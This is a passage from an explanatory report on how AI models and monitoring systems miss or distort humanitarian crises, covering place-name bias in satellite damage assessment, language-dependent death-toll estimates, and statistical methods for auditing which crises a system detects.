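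Next, the researchers blocked later parts of the request from drawing on the place and date. Models process a request through many layers, and in each layer a word can take in information from earlier words. In the nine of ten models that had shown the effect on these images, blocking only the final answer from taking in the place and date changed false alarms by at most 1.9 percentage points. When the researchers also blocked the words of the question, false alarms fell from 32.8% to 11.3%, slightly below the 13.6% without any place name. The name therefore affects how the model processes the question, mainly in the middle layers, and the question then affects the answer.

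The effect reaches many more images than the false alarms suggest. The researchers measured it in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no")

Here, ln is the natural logarithm. A value above zero means "yes" is more likely than "no". If a place name adds 1 to the log-odds, a 20% chance of "yes" rises to about 40%, and the most likely answer is still "no". A 40% chance rises to about 64%, and the answer changes to "yes". In the nine models, the place and date raised the log-odds on 80.5% of the intact images but changed the answer on only 22%.

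Sharper images alone are therefore unlikely to solve the problem in these models. Only the companies that build proprietary models can run the same tests on them, and those models may work differently internally.

### The cost of each safeguard

Chen and colleagues tested several common safeguards against the effect of naming a place and date. Without any safeguard, naming them raised false alarms by 14.5 points, although this baseline differs for tests that used fewer models.

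| Safeguard | Remaining rise in false alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to use only visible evidence | 3.3 points | Recall falls by 21.3 points |
| Withhold damage reports with stated confidence below 95 out of 100 | 4.0 points | Recall falls by 20.8 points, and 26.2% of cases get no answer |
| Accept an answer only if five attempts agree | 13.0 points, from 13.1 | 17.3% of cases get no answer |
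| Let the model run a damage-detection tool | 6.0 to 7.8 points, from 16.2 | Recall falls by 4.3 points |
| Withhold answers that change when the name is added | None, by design | 16.5% of cases get no answer |

Instructions to rely on the image made the models less likely to report damage, whether or not it was real. Filtering by confidence worked badly because the models' median confidence was 85 out of 100 for false alarms and 90 for correct reports. Repeated attempts tended to produce the same mistake. A majority vote of all 27 models still left a rise of 12.3 points because the models shared the error.

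A separate damage detector does better, but the language model can still override it. Even when the researchers put the true percentage of damaged buildings in the request, naming the place and date raised false alarms by 6.6 points. Extra training on satellite images didn't reliably solve the problem either. The effect was six times as large in GeoChat, which had such training, as in the model it was built from.

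The last safeguard in the table looks the most useful for an agency that has analysts. It flags the cases in which the place name decides the answer, so people can check those images. An agency without analysts would have no answer for about one case in six, so it may do better to let a conventional damage detector, which doesn't use the place name, make the final assessment.

### Death tolls in the language of the attacker

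People also ask AI models about crises directly, and the language of the question can change the answer. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinian targets and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets. They gave the date and place of each strike and asked every question 50 times in each side's language.

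GPT-3.5 gave death tolls about 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. It was also more likely in the attacker's language to deny that the strike had happened or to describe a different event. Some Turkish answers about strikes on Kurdish targets described 13 Turkish captives whom Kurdish militants had killed in a cave. Counting denials and wrong events as zero deaths widens the average gap to more than 50%.

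The higher number wasn't necessarily more accurate. When the researchers searched Arabic news reports, they found much lower death tolls than GPT-3.5 had given in either language. If a strike killed 10 people and GPT-3.5 answered 30 in Arabic and 20 in Hebrew, the lower answer would be closer to the truth. Steinert and Kazenwadel think GPT-3.5 often supplied numbers from more famous attacks. If so, a better-known attack could obscure one with few deaths, even when the question is asked in the victims' language.

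The denials may have a simpler cause, since the researchers found a death toll in Turkish news for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. A check with GPT-4 on ten strikes from each conflict showed the same pattern, but both models are now old, and neither test used web search.

### What newer tests find

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, tested more recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 112 languages. The models rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin then calculated:

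balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

The scale runs from −100 to 100, and negative scores indicate a lean towards Ukraine. The models' average score was negative in every language: −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, for example. The lean tended to be weaker in the languages of countries whose governments and public were more favourable to Russia.

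Propaganda in the training text could explain this, as Chupilkin suggests. In small languages, poor comprehension could also contribute. A model that barely understood the statements might give both sides middling scores, which would bring the balance closer to zero and look like a shift towards Russia. Poor comprehension can't easily explain the results in Russian or Chinese. The study shows that current models still give different answers in different languages, but it measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether the death tolls they give still differ.

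A model's stereotypes can also vary with the language. *WarBias* (2026) tested six models on the same sentences about veterans and displaced people in Ukrainian and English. In Ukrainian, four models preferred stereotypical sentences about at least one of these groups, while the English results were mostly balanced.

Most current assistants can search the web, which should help with recent events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search for two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day articles from six BBC services. The chatbots answered 79% of questions correctly in Hindi and 89–91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish.

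The French questions came from the BBC's service for Africa, so asking about African news in a language other than English was not enough to cause a large drop. The chatbots could also read and write Hindi well, but their main difficulty was finding the right page. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, for example, chatbots answered 10–12% based on English pages, while the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%.

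Many of the Hindi errors concerned incidents in villages and other local details. BBC Hindi published more local stories than some of the other services, which explains only part of the gap. Even if a flood victim's neighbour reported the facts accurately in Hindi, a chatbot that reads Hindi well could still answer from an English article about a different district.

These scores probably overstate how well chatbots answer questions about obscure crises. The BBC is easy to find online, and each question came with five possible answers. In a one-day test without the options, accuracy fell by about 16 points.

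### Which crises do assistants mention?

There seems to be no published audit comparing the crises that current assistants name or rank as the world's worst with the number of people in need. The studies here don't test the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, or the feeds that select posts for users. Results from chatbots can't fill that gap, because a feed may select posts based on a user's past clicks, while a chatbot usually responds to a question.

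The closest evidence is about which sources AI models cite. African Arguments' *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* describes an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. The auditor asked them about conflict, hunger, displacement and similar problems in ten African countries and examined 1,083 citations. Only 5.5% were to organisations based in the country asked about, while 68.8% were to UN agencies and other multilateral bodies.

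Kenya accounted for 31 of the 60 local citations. None of the 100 citations about the Democratic Republic of the Congo came from an organisation based there, and none of the citations about Sudan came from a Sudanese organisation. All the questions were in English, which probably reduced the number of French and Arabic sources. The audit also didn't count how many suitable local sources existed.

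A citation to an international body can hide local work, as with the Red Cross report on the 2018 Sudan floods. The audit therefore shows which organisations get the credit and the clicks, but it doesn't show that the answers lack local knowledge.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) examines whether models treat heavily and lightly covered conflicts differently. It compares the number of English-language articles in GDELT with the number of events in ACLED for 22 countries between 2020 and 2026. Israel had 63.9 articles per event, about 220 times Myanmar's 0.29. Ukraine had only 4.2 because ACLED recorded so many events there.

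Nemkova then gave two models from 2024 the name of a country and a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths in the conflict would rise by more than 30% over their recent level. Llama 3.3 predicted an increase in all 210 test cases from the seven least-covered countries, but deaths rose that much in only 53. GPT-4o did not predict an increase in any of the 120 cases from the four most-covered countries, though five occurred. An agency could not use Llama's answers to tell which crises in the neglected countries were getting worse.

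A simple statistical model made better predictions, but it had data on deaths in the most recent weeks. The language models at first had no such data, so they could do little except rely on a country's reputation. Adding event counts for three earlier months generally made their predictions worse, but those counts still left out deaths. Only four of the 22 countries had heavy coverage, which is too few for firm conclusions about its effect, and two of them, Belarus and Poland, had no increases to predict.

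More attention doesn't guarantee better answers. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine model configurations for faults such as presenting genocide denial as a legitimate opinion. Conversations about Israel–Palestine and Russia–Ukraine had the worst average scores, while those about Rwanda and its neighbours were among the best. Famous conflicts may have more propaganda online as well as more reliable facts. The test used only 15 basic scenarios, and some conflicts may have produced harder questions than others, but the results are still a reason not to treat the amount of coverage as a measure of quality.

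### The feedback loop in Yemen

Attention can bring money for collecting data, and better data can attract more attention. A neglected population may then stay neglected because nobody has evidence of how badly it needs help. Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing data bias in crisis information management*, found people describing such a loop in Yemen's humanitarian response. They interviewed 25 analysts and managers in early 2021, 20 from aid organisations and five from donors, and examined 47 reports and datasets.

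Funding for work on sexual violence is an example of this loop. An organisation may need shelters and psychological support for the people who come forward before it can collect evidence safely, but donors hesitate to pay for these without evidence that the problem is widespread. Without the money, the organisation can't collect the evidence that would strengthen its next funding request. Interviewees also said that donors paid for data on their own priorities, which then supported more spending on those priorities.

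The study also found causes of missing data that more attention alone wouldn't fix. Authorities refused permits and deleted survey questions about domestic violence and child soldiers. Fighting kept survey teams away, and some samples contained far more men than women. A map of food insecurity, which donors used to decide where to send emergency food, had no data for the most densely populated areas. Most of these areas were controlled by the Houthi movement or contested by the warring parties. One interviewee said that year's assessment covered only southern governorates, with about 30% of the population.

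An AI system trained on that map could learn a lot about hunger in the south and nothing about hunger in the north. Paulus and colleagues didn't study an AI system, though, or measure the effect better data would have had on funding.

Weak data can also make a crisis look worse than it is. The Sana'a Center, a Yemeni think tank, argues that aid organisations kept exaggerating needs to keep donors interested, and that poor data helped them do so. A crisis can be both exaggerated and partly overlooked, because a country can receive plenty of attention while some of its people or problems receive almost none. *Making sense of shaky data in humanitarian crises* adds that politics and organisational interests often influence aid decisions more than data do, so better evidence may not bring help.

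### How much of the AI loop has anyone shown?

With AI in the loop, news coverage would shape a model's knowledge, that knowledge would shape its assessments, and the assessments would influence aid decisions, which would in turn affect news coverage. The evidence is much stronger for some of these links than for others.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage makes official help more likely | Studies of competing news and US disaster relief | Shown for one US office |
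| Lack of evidence and lack of funding reinforce each other | Interviews in Yemen | Described by participants, size unknown |
| More text about a disaster gives a model more knowledge of it | Public training data of OLMo-2 | Correlation |
| Naming a known disaster site increases damage reports | Experiments with 27 models | Shown |
| A model's reports redirect real rescue teams or money | Simulated decisions only | Conjecture |
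| Redirected aid produces more news and data for training later models | None | Conjecture |

Even if every link exists, the gap between two places won't necessarily grow. Suppose two regions have equal needs, but the first starts with 60% of the attention, so the ratio between them is 1.5 to 1. A simple model of the loop is:

next ratio = (current ratio)ᵏ

The exponent k describes how strongly attention responds to the data that earlier attention produced. The imbalance persists if k is 1, grows if k is above 1, and fades if k is below 1. The table shows the first region's share of attention.

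| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 65% |
| 2 | 53% | 60% | 71% |
| 3 | 51% | 60% | 80% |

None of these studies estimates k, and it probably varies. A feed that promotes whatever people already click on could push k above 1, while an agency that sets aside money for neglected areas could push it below 1. A sudden catastrophe can bring attention to a place that had almost none, whatever the value of k.

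An agency can weaken the loop even if it doesn't know k, by spending part of its survey budget according to where people live, without asking for prior evidence of need. It would still have needed a permit to carry out surveys in northern Yemen.

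## How can one test which crises a system misses?

An aid agency that sets aside money for neglected areas has to find out where its monitoring system fails. Missed crises produce no alerts, so the agency needs a list of crises that doesn't depend on the system's sources. It can then check which of those crises the system found.

The basic audit has five steps:

1. Before looking at any results, decide which events count, which groups to compare, and how closely an alert must agree with an event to count as a match.
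2. Take every event that fits from a reference catalogue.
3. Search for a matching alert for each event.
4. Check a random sample of matches and misses by hand in each group.
5. Compare recall and delay between the groups, using events of similar severity.

Average detection delay can mislead because it leaves out the crises a system never detects. Suppose 100 crises happen in each of two regions. In the first, the system finds 40 within a day and another 40 later that week. In the second, it finds 20, all within a day, and misses the rest. The average delay is shorter in the second region, even though the system misses far more crises there. The auditor should instead report the share of all crises found by a given time. After a day, this is 40% in the first region and 20% in the second. After a week, it is 80% and 20%.

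The catalogue also needs the right start date for each crisis. The Dartmouth Flood Observatory dated the start of the 2018 Sudan floods nine days after the flood in El Nuhud. An alert issued ten days after the town flooded would look only one day late when judged by that entry.

### An incomplete catalogue can still work

One can measure a system's recall against an incomplete reference catalogue, provided the catalogue's gaps are unrelated to the system's. Suppose the system finds 30 of a region's 100 crises and the catalogue lists 50. If their gaps are unrelated, the system will have found about 15 of the 50, which gives the correct recall of 30%. If both depend on the same newspapers, the overlap might be 25, which would raise measured recall to 50%.

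Shared sources distort measured recall less where reporting is good. In a region where the system finds 80 of 100 crises, the catalogue might list 95 of the 100, including 78 of the 80 the system found. Measured recall would then be 82%, close to the true 80%. The true gap in recall between the two regions is 50 percentage points, but the audit measures only 32.

Using only events that appear in several databases removes doubtful records, but it can remove real crises that only one database recorded. Lorini and colleagues used this rule in their study of floods in Wikipedia and asked experts to examine 20 of the excluded records. The experts mostly attributed the exclusions to differences in definition. For instance, FloodList included landslides during storms, and EM-DAT included wind and sand storms. But the rule excluded over 500 records, so a sample of 20 could easily have missed some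 real floods.

### How matching can create a false gap

Databases often give different dates for the same event. FloodList dated a flood in Angola to 5–7 March 2016, while EM-DAT and the Dartmouth Flood Observatory gave 1–10 March. An alert on 9 March would therefore match the second range but not FloodList's, unless the auditor allowed a few days' difference.

A strict matching rule lowers measured recall most in places with poor records. Suppose the system finds 60 of 100 crises in each of two districts. If bad dates cause the auditor to reject 5% of the correct matches in the first district and 30% in the second, measured recall is 57% in the first and 42% in the second, even though true recall is 60% in both.

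A loose rule favours places where the system raises many alerts, because some will match a missed crisis by accident. If alerts arrive at random, the chance of at least one accidental match is:

chance match = 1 − e^(−r × w)

Here, r is the average number of alerts per day and w is the number of days in which an alert would count. With a 14-day window, each missed crisis has an 86% chance of an accidental match in a country with one alert a week, and a 13% chance in a country with one alert every 100 days. Even if the system had missed every crisis in both countries, the audit would show a large gap in their detection rates.

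The auditor can estimate this error by moving every date in the catalogue by exactly a year, which keeps the seasons in place, and matching again. Nearly all the new matches will be accidental. The corrected recall is:

recall = (measured recall − chance match) ÷ (1 − chance match)

If measured recall is 93% and the chance of an accidental match is 86%, the system really found only about half of the crises.

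Matching alerts to events by distance creates similar problems. News-based records of clashes in Afghanistan had larger location errors farther from populated areas, so a rule that accepted only alerts within 15 km would have rejected more correct matches in the countryside. An auditor can try several distances and publish all the results, since a gap that appears at only one distance is probably caused by the matching rule.

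A matching program can be accurate on average and still match some events badly. The keyword method that Cai and colleagues tested on news articles did fairly well on average, but its precision was as low as 21% for some events and its recall as low as 27%. If the badly matched events are mostly in one region, the program's errors there will look like a flaw in the news coverage. The hand checks therefore need a separate sample from each group.

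### How many more deaths does it take?

Wikipedia covered about 78% of the terrorist attacks in Western countries that a specialist database had recorded, but only 28% of those elsewhere, according to a comparison that Lorini and colleagues cite. Such a gap is hard to interpret without knowing how deadly the attacks were. Logistic regression can compare events with different death tolls:

logit P(detected) = a + b·ln(deaths) + c·group

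Logit is another name for log-odds. The group is 0 for well-covered places and 1 for disadvantaged ones. The coefficient b measures how much a higher death toll helps detection, c measures how much being in the disadvantaged group changes detection, and a sets the starting level.

To find how many deaths give both groups the same chance, set their equations equal. If D₀ is the death toll in the well-covered group and D₁ the toll in the disadvantaged group, then:

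b·ln(D₀) = b·ln(D₁) + c

D₁ ÷ D₀ = exp(−c ÷ b)

This is the equal-detection ratio. With b = 1 and c = −2.3, it is about 10, so a crisis in the disadvantaged group must cause about ten times as many deaths to have the same chance of detection. The table uses these values and a = −2.3.

| Deaths | Chance of detection, well-covered group | Chance of detection, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
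| 10 | 50% | 9% |
| 100 | 91% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 91% |

The gap in detection between the two groups is largest for medium-sized crises. In both groups, the system usually misses the smallest crises and finds most of the largest ones.

The Wikipedia figures for terrorism correspond to a c of about −2.2. If b were 1, an attack outside the West would need about nine times as many deaths as one in the West to have the same chance of an article. This is only an illustration, because the comparison doesn't estimate b or adjust for deaths.

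The ratio is very sensitive to b. If c stays at −2.3, the ratio is about 3 when b is 2 and about 100 when b is 0.5. In the Wikipedia flood study, the hit rates imply a b of about 0.16 between floods with one to nine deaths and those with 10 to 99, and about 0.64 between floods with 10 to 99 deaths and deadlier ones, if typical deaths rise tenfold from each category to the next. The raw difference between Africa and Asia corresponds to a c of about −0.77, which gives a ratio of more than 120 when b is 0.16 and about 3 when b is 0.64. An auditor should therefore publish a margin of error for the ratio and each group's chance of detection at a few death tolls.

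### When the death toll is wrong or missing

The formula doesn't work for a crisis with no deaths, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In the flood study, 30% of the events in the table of death tolls had killed nobody. A common solution is to add one to every death toll, but then the ratio applies to deaths plus one, which matters for small disasters.

Missing death tolls are harder to handle. Cai and colleagues replaced them with the average number of deaths per event. When they checked 20 disasters without a recorded toll, they found online evidence of deaths in about half, but an exact number for only three. If tolls are missing more often in poor countries, this substitution can make the severity adjustment wrong for the very countries the audit is about.

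Officials may also count only some of the dead. If they count every death in the well-covered group but only half in the disadvantaged one, an equal-detection ratio of 10 based on recorded deaths is 20 based on actual deaths.

Deaths aren't always the right measure of severity. A flood can leave 50,000 people homeless without killing anyone, and earthquakes of the same strength kill more people where buildings are weak. An auditor can repeat the comparison using the number of people affected or the strength of the hazard. If the gap appears with every measure, differences in severity are less likely to explain it.

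### Five events out of ten

Even a perfect catalogue can't give a reliable result from a handful of events. The table shows 95% intervals for recall, calculated with the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples.

| Events found | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0–56% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24–76% |
| 25 of 50 | 50% | 37–63% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40–60% |
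| 500 of 1,000 | 50% | 47–53% |

With ten events, the auditor can't distinguish a system that finds a quarter of crises from one that finds three-quarters. The audit needs about 93 events in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recalls of 50% and 30%. Few countries have that many recorded floods in a few years, let alone a single district or language group.

Evaluators often leave out places with few events. Lorini and colleagues ranked only countries with at least five floods, and Google's test of its flash-flood model used a ten-flood minimum. Such rules can remove the worst blind spots from the results.

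The auditor could collect more years of data, although the system may have changed over that time, or pool data from similar places, such as rural districts that share a language. A statistical model can also combine each country's results with the average for its region. Suppose a system finds none of a country's three recorded floods. If recall for the region is 60% and the model gives that figure as much weight as ten extra floods, the estimate for the country is (0 + 6) ÷ (3 + 10), or 46%. This may be a sensible guess, but it relies mostly on data from other countries. A published table should mark the country as "not adequately tested" and give the original count of zero out of three.

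### What EM-DAT leaves out

EM-DAT is one of the most widely used reference catalogues for disasters. Its *Known Issues and Limitations* says that its coverage of sub-Saharan Africa is relatively poor, both in which disasters it lists and in the harm it records for them. Disasters just large enough to qualify are also more likely to be missing than very large ones. EM-DAT strongly recommends leaving out data from before 2000 when studying trends, because much of the earlier increase in recorded disasters reflects better reporting.

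EM-DAT's entry rules may also tempt governments to hide deaths. *Disaster Data's Shaky Foundations Undermine Relief*, published by In Development, argues that a government can keep a disaster out of the database by admitting to only nine deaths. EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria* also admit disasters on grounds other than deaths, so this would work only if the disaster were small or the government hid other information too.

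The harm recorded for a listed disaster can be incomplete too. EM-DAT usually counts people who die during a flood but may miss those who later die of diseases spread by dirty water. It misses deaths from drought because its sources treat them as indirect. An auditor who adjusted for recorded deaths would therefore treat a deadly drought as a mild one, and a system's failure to detect it would seem minor.

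PreventionWeb's *What makes an epidemic a disaster* reports that EM-DAT also covers epidemics inconsistently and has no standard method for deciding which outbreaks to include.

### Africa's missing heatwaves

The gap is most striking for heat. Harrington and Otto (2020) compared EM-DAT with weather data in *Reconciling theory with the reality of African heatwaves*. According to Nexus Media News, they found records of only two heatwaves in sub-Saharan Africa since 1900, compared with 83 in Europe in the previous 40 years. Yet observations and climate models both show that the region is a centre of heatwave activity, Harrington said in a University of Oxford statement (2020).

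In 1992, southern Africa had more than four months of extreme heat. The University of Oxford's *The Importance of Recording Heatwaves* says EM-DAT has no record of it. European health authorities, by contrast, generally activate heat plans when they expect more than three days of high temperatures. The article attributes Africa's missing records partly to sparse weather data and a lack of institutional resources.

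Researchers could identify the 1992 heat afterwards from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. But Carbon Brief's *Why Africa's heatwaves are a forgotten impact of climate change* says nobody has documented any harm from it. The heat coincided with one of the region's most widespread droughts, which may have drawn attention away from the heat's effects. The weather record can therefore show that a dangerous event happened, but it can't show how many people died.

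More recent figures suggest that the imbalance continues, but they are weaker evidence. EM-DAT lists 275 heatwaves from 2000 to 2024, and 32% of them were in Japan, India, Pakistan, the United States, Belgium, France and the United Kingdom. These seven countries have more than a quarter of the world's people, so 32% of the heatwaves isn't surprising in itself.

An auditor who tested a heat-warning system against the two African records would learn almost nothing. Even if the system found both, its recall of 100% would have a 95% interval from 34% to 100%.

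Severity is also hard to compare. EM-DAT (2026) updated its archive with an estimate of 62,557 deaths from the 2024 European heatwave. Researchers usually produce such estimates by comparing the number of deaths in hot weather with the number normally expected. They can't do this where most deaths go unregistered, so an equally deadly African heatwave could be recorded with no deaths or left out of the archive.

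### Catalogues that lose their funding

An audit that compares years also needs a consistent catalogue. The EM-DAT database costs about €300,000 a year to run, and USAID, the former US aid agency, paid 90% of that until 2025 (Dunne, 2026, *EM-DAT*). In May 2026, the database's director said that potential new funders had sent positive signals but had made no written commitments.

EM-DAT is still running, and on 16 November 2026 it published a new version of its documentation and a new licence for its data. But a smaller budget could affect what its staff record. If they had time only for major disasters, a monitoring system's measured recall would rise, because the test would no longer include the small disasters that the system usually misses.

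In *The emergency events database, EM-DAT, must be preserved*, Speybroeck, Noy and colleagues (2026) call for several funders to share the cost and for regional data centres to help fill the gaps. Some of them work on the database, so they have an interest in its survival, but its users make a similar case. Dewald van Niekerk, who also signed the article and uses EM-DAT in reports for the African Union, told Dunne that not all African governments can compile their own records and that existing records are too fragmented to compare.

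Another organisation can sometimes take over a catalogue. The US government stopped updating its count of billion-dollar weather disasters in 2025, and the research group Climate Central now publishes one. *In 2025, the US suffered a billion-dollar disaster every 10 days* (Simon, 2026) reports that Climate Central's list includes 23 disasters in 2025, which killed 276 people. The list suits an audit of economic losses, but its threshold is a poor choice for human harm because a storm can more easily cause a billion dollars in damage where property is expensive.

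### Do population maps miss villages?

When nobody has counted the people affected by a disaster, researchers often estimate the number from a gridded population map, which divides the world into small squares and estimates how many people live in each. Mapmakers usually start with census totals for larger areas and spread them across the squares, often according to where satellites detect buildings. GDACS also uses population data to estimate the impact of earthquakes, so an error in the map can affect both its alerts and the results of an audit.

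*Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) tested five global population maps with data from 307 dam projects in 35 countries. Dam authorities had reported how many people they moved before each reservoir filled. The researchers laid each reservoir's outline over a population map from five to nine years before the dam's completion and added up the people inside. The maps showed between 53% and 84% fewer people than the authorities had reported.

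This doesn't mean that the world has billions of uncounted people. Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) argue in *Billions uncounted?* that the maps often put villagers in the nearest larger settlement, so the total for the wider area can still be right. They also point out that some residents leave long before a dam is finished. Germany's Brombachsee project took almost 30 years, and the authorities bought the settlements soon after it began. A map from shortly before completion would correctly show few people there, but this would count as an error in the comparison. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had tested dates five years earlier and report that their conclusions held, although even those dates may be too late for a project as slow as Brombachsee.

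Another objection is that a small error can be a large percentage when few people are involved. About 13 people still lived in the area of another German reservoir when the authorities resettled them. If a map showed seven, it would miss only six people, but that is nearly half. This problem weakens the study's figure for Germany, which rests on three dams and about 100 people. It hardly affects the overall figures, because the researchers added up the people at all the dams before calculating the percentages.

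The choice of countries matters more. China had 203 of the 307 dams, and leaving it out greatly changes the results for individual maps. GRUMP's shortfall drops from 67% to 12%, while WorldPop's rises from 53% to 71%. The data also end in 2010, by which time WorldPop's shortfall had fallen to 32%, from about 80% in 2000.

WorldPop, whose staff helped write a reply to the study, says that population maps don't automatically account for new reservoirs. It also says the differences between the datasets largely disappear when the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. This supports the idea that the maps put people in the wrong squares, but doesn't prove it, because maps based on the same incomplete census could agree with one another and all be wrong.

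In November 2026, the original researchers added a note to Aalto University's announcement of the study, saying that people the maps put in the wrong place may still have been counted. The two sides therefore disagree less than the headlines suggest.

Putting people in the wrong place is still a serious error in an audit of local crises. Suppose 1,000 people live in a narrow valley, but the map puts 600 of them in a town four kilometres away. If the valley floods, the map shows 400 people affected. The auditor would then compare the flood with much smaller disasters elsewhere and underestimate how badly the system had failed. Moving the boundary by a few kilometres and checking whether the result changes would reveal the problem, and a local count of houses could correct it.

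### Starting from instruments instead of reports

Seismometers and satellites can record an event that no reporter has heard of, which makes them useful references for systems that read news or social media. But each records only part of what makes an event a crisis.

| Record | What it can show without a witness | What it can miss or can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic network | The time, place and strength of an earthquake | Small earthquakes far from any station, collapsed houses, injuries |
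| Radar flood map | Water on the ground when the satellite passes | Floods that drain between passes, water among buildings or under trees, deaths |
| Weather reconstruction | Unusual heat or rain | Local extremes, illness, deaths |
| Satellite images of damage | Burnt or collapsed buildings | Killings, kidnappings, hunger |

Radar works through clouds, but it still misses floods that start and end between satellite passes. A satellite that passes every six days has about a one-in-six chance of capturing a one-day flood and a one-in-two chance of capturing a three-day flood. A catalogue of radar maps will therefore contain too few flash floods, however severe they were.

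Some satellite records also depend on people, such as the maps that the EU's Copernicus emergency service makes when authorities ask for them. Lorini and colleagues considered using these maps as a reference for floods, but found they covered only a tenth of the events in the other sources. Authorities had asked for help only when they couldn't cope alone. A list of these requests leaves out disasters that nobody reported to the service, so it isn't the independent record an auditor wants from satellites.

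For earthquakes, Cai and colleagues used a US Geological Survey list that includes those of magnitude 4.5 or higher worldwide. After removing the many that harmed nobody, an auditor can use such a list as a strong check on whether the news missed an earthquake.

The area of a hazard also differs from the area of its effects, as de Brito and colleagues caution. For example, a flood can close a road and leave a dry village without medicine. The auditor therefore has to ask people whether they were harmed.

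One workable test is to identify events with instruments and then check a random sample of them on the ground. Suppose radar maps show 100 floods in inhabited areas with phone coverage and 100 in inhabited areas without it. The auditor randomly picks 40 from each group and asks local officials, health workers or residents whether the flood hurt or displaced anyone. They confirm harm in 30 of the floods with phone coverage and 24 of those without. If the system had found 21 of the 30 and six of the 24, its recall is 70% in areas with coverage and 25% in areas without it.

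The 95% intervals are 52–83% and 12–45%, so the gap is clear even in a survey this small. The survey can include floods that no database lists, because its sample doesn't come from reports. Places without phones are hard to survey, but leaving them out would recreate the blind spot, so the budget has to cover some visits.

No instrument records epidemics the way seismometers record earthquakes. Confirming an outbreak usually takes a laboratory test, and finding one that the health system missed may require interviews about recent illnesses and deaths. Violence is also hard to measure from satellite or aerial images, because a massacre can leave buildings undamaged.

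### What a coverage statement should contain

People who use a monitoring system need the results of these tests in a form they can check. A coverage statement is a published account of what a system can detect, where it has been tested and what it misses. The example below is for an invented flood monitor.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Events covered | Floods that killed, injured or displaced anyone |
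| Sources | 3,200 news websites in 14 languages, with no radio or private messages |
| Areas without a source | 38 districts, listed by name |
| Recall by group | 21 of 30 with phone coverage, 6 of 24 without |
| Delay | Share of all floods found within one, three and seven days |
| Severity | Equal-detection ratio with its margin of error |
| Reference | Radar maps checked by local interviews, with the matching rules |
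| Not adequately tested | 61 districts with fewer than ten known floods |
| Recent changes | Lost access to one social media platform in March |

The statement should also give the date of the test, because a system can lose a source overnight without any change in its software.

The operator should also show the untested districts on the map itself, in a different colour from districts where the system works and has found nothing. An official who opens the map during an emergency is unlikely to read a separate document first.

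De Brito and colleagues provide a checklist for researchers who extract the effects of disasters from text, and it covers most of what a coverage statement needs. They want each study to report at least its sources, languages, time period, filtering, definitions and likely biases. They also recommend recording where each piece of information came from and comparing the results with other databases, using EM-DAT for calibration rather than as the truth.

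But their main accuracy test checks whether software has correctly read a set of documents. A dataset could do very well on that test and still miss most crises in a region where nobody writes the documents. The checklist is also voluntary and is presented as a reference, not as rigid requirements. EM-DAT's list of its own limitations is a good model of openness about bias, but it doesn't estimate what share of each region's disasters the database misses.

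The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to describe, where appropriate, how well a system performs for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. The Act's high-risk list includes software that prioritizes emergency calls, but it probably wouldn't cover a global monitor that reads news. An aid agency that pays for such a monitor can still require a coverage statement in the contract.

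## How can crises that appear on no list be estimated?

A coverage statement can give recall only for crises that somebody has recorded or an auditor has confirmed. Researchers can use the overlap between separate lists to estimate how many crises nobody has recorded. This method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and check what share of the next catch carries a mark.

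Let N be the unknown number of crises, n₁ the number on the first list, n₂ the number on the second and m the number on both. If the second list contains the same share of the first list's crises as of all crises, then:

m ÷ n₁ ≈ n₂ ÷ N

Rearranging this gives:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

With 60 crises on the first list, 50 on the second and 30 on both, the estimated total is 100. The two lists together contain 80 different crises, so about 20 are on neither.

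The formula works only if researchers match the lists correctly. If they miss ten of the 30 shared crises because spellings or dates differ, the estimate rises to 150. The lists also have to be independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a crisis's chance of being on the other. If the compilers of the second list copied some entries from the first, the overlap might rise to 40, which would lower the estimate to 75. Compilers of flood databases do copy from one another, as they did with the death toll for the 2018 Sudan floods. Every crisis must also have the same chance of appearing on a given list, which is rarely true where coverage is uneven.

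### When one region hides another

Suppose a connected region and an unconnected region each have 100 crises. Each list includes any given crisis with probability 0.8 in the connected region and 0.1 in the unconnected region. The table shows the average counts.

| | Connected region | Unconnected region | Both regions pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of crises | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| On each list | 80 | 10 | 90 |
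| On both lists | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| On at least one list | 96 | 19 | 115 |
| Estimate | 100 | 100 | 125 |

The pooled estimate is that the lists miss about ten crises, but they actually miss 85, 81 of them in the unconnected region. Crises in the connected region make up most of both lists and usually appear on both, so the lists look almost complete.

Estimating each region separately, which statisticians call stratification, gives the correct total of 200 with these average counts. But the estimate for the unconnected region depends on a single crisis that appears on both lists. If each list contains ten of that region's 100 crises, chance alone produces the following results.

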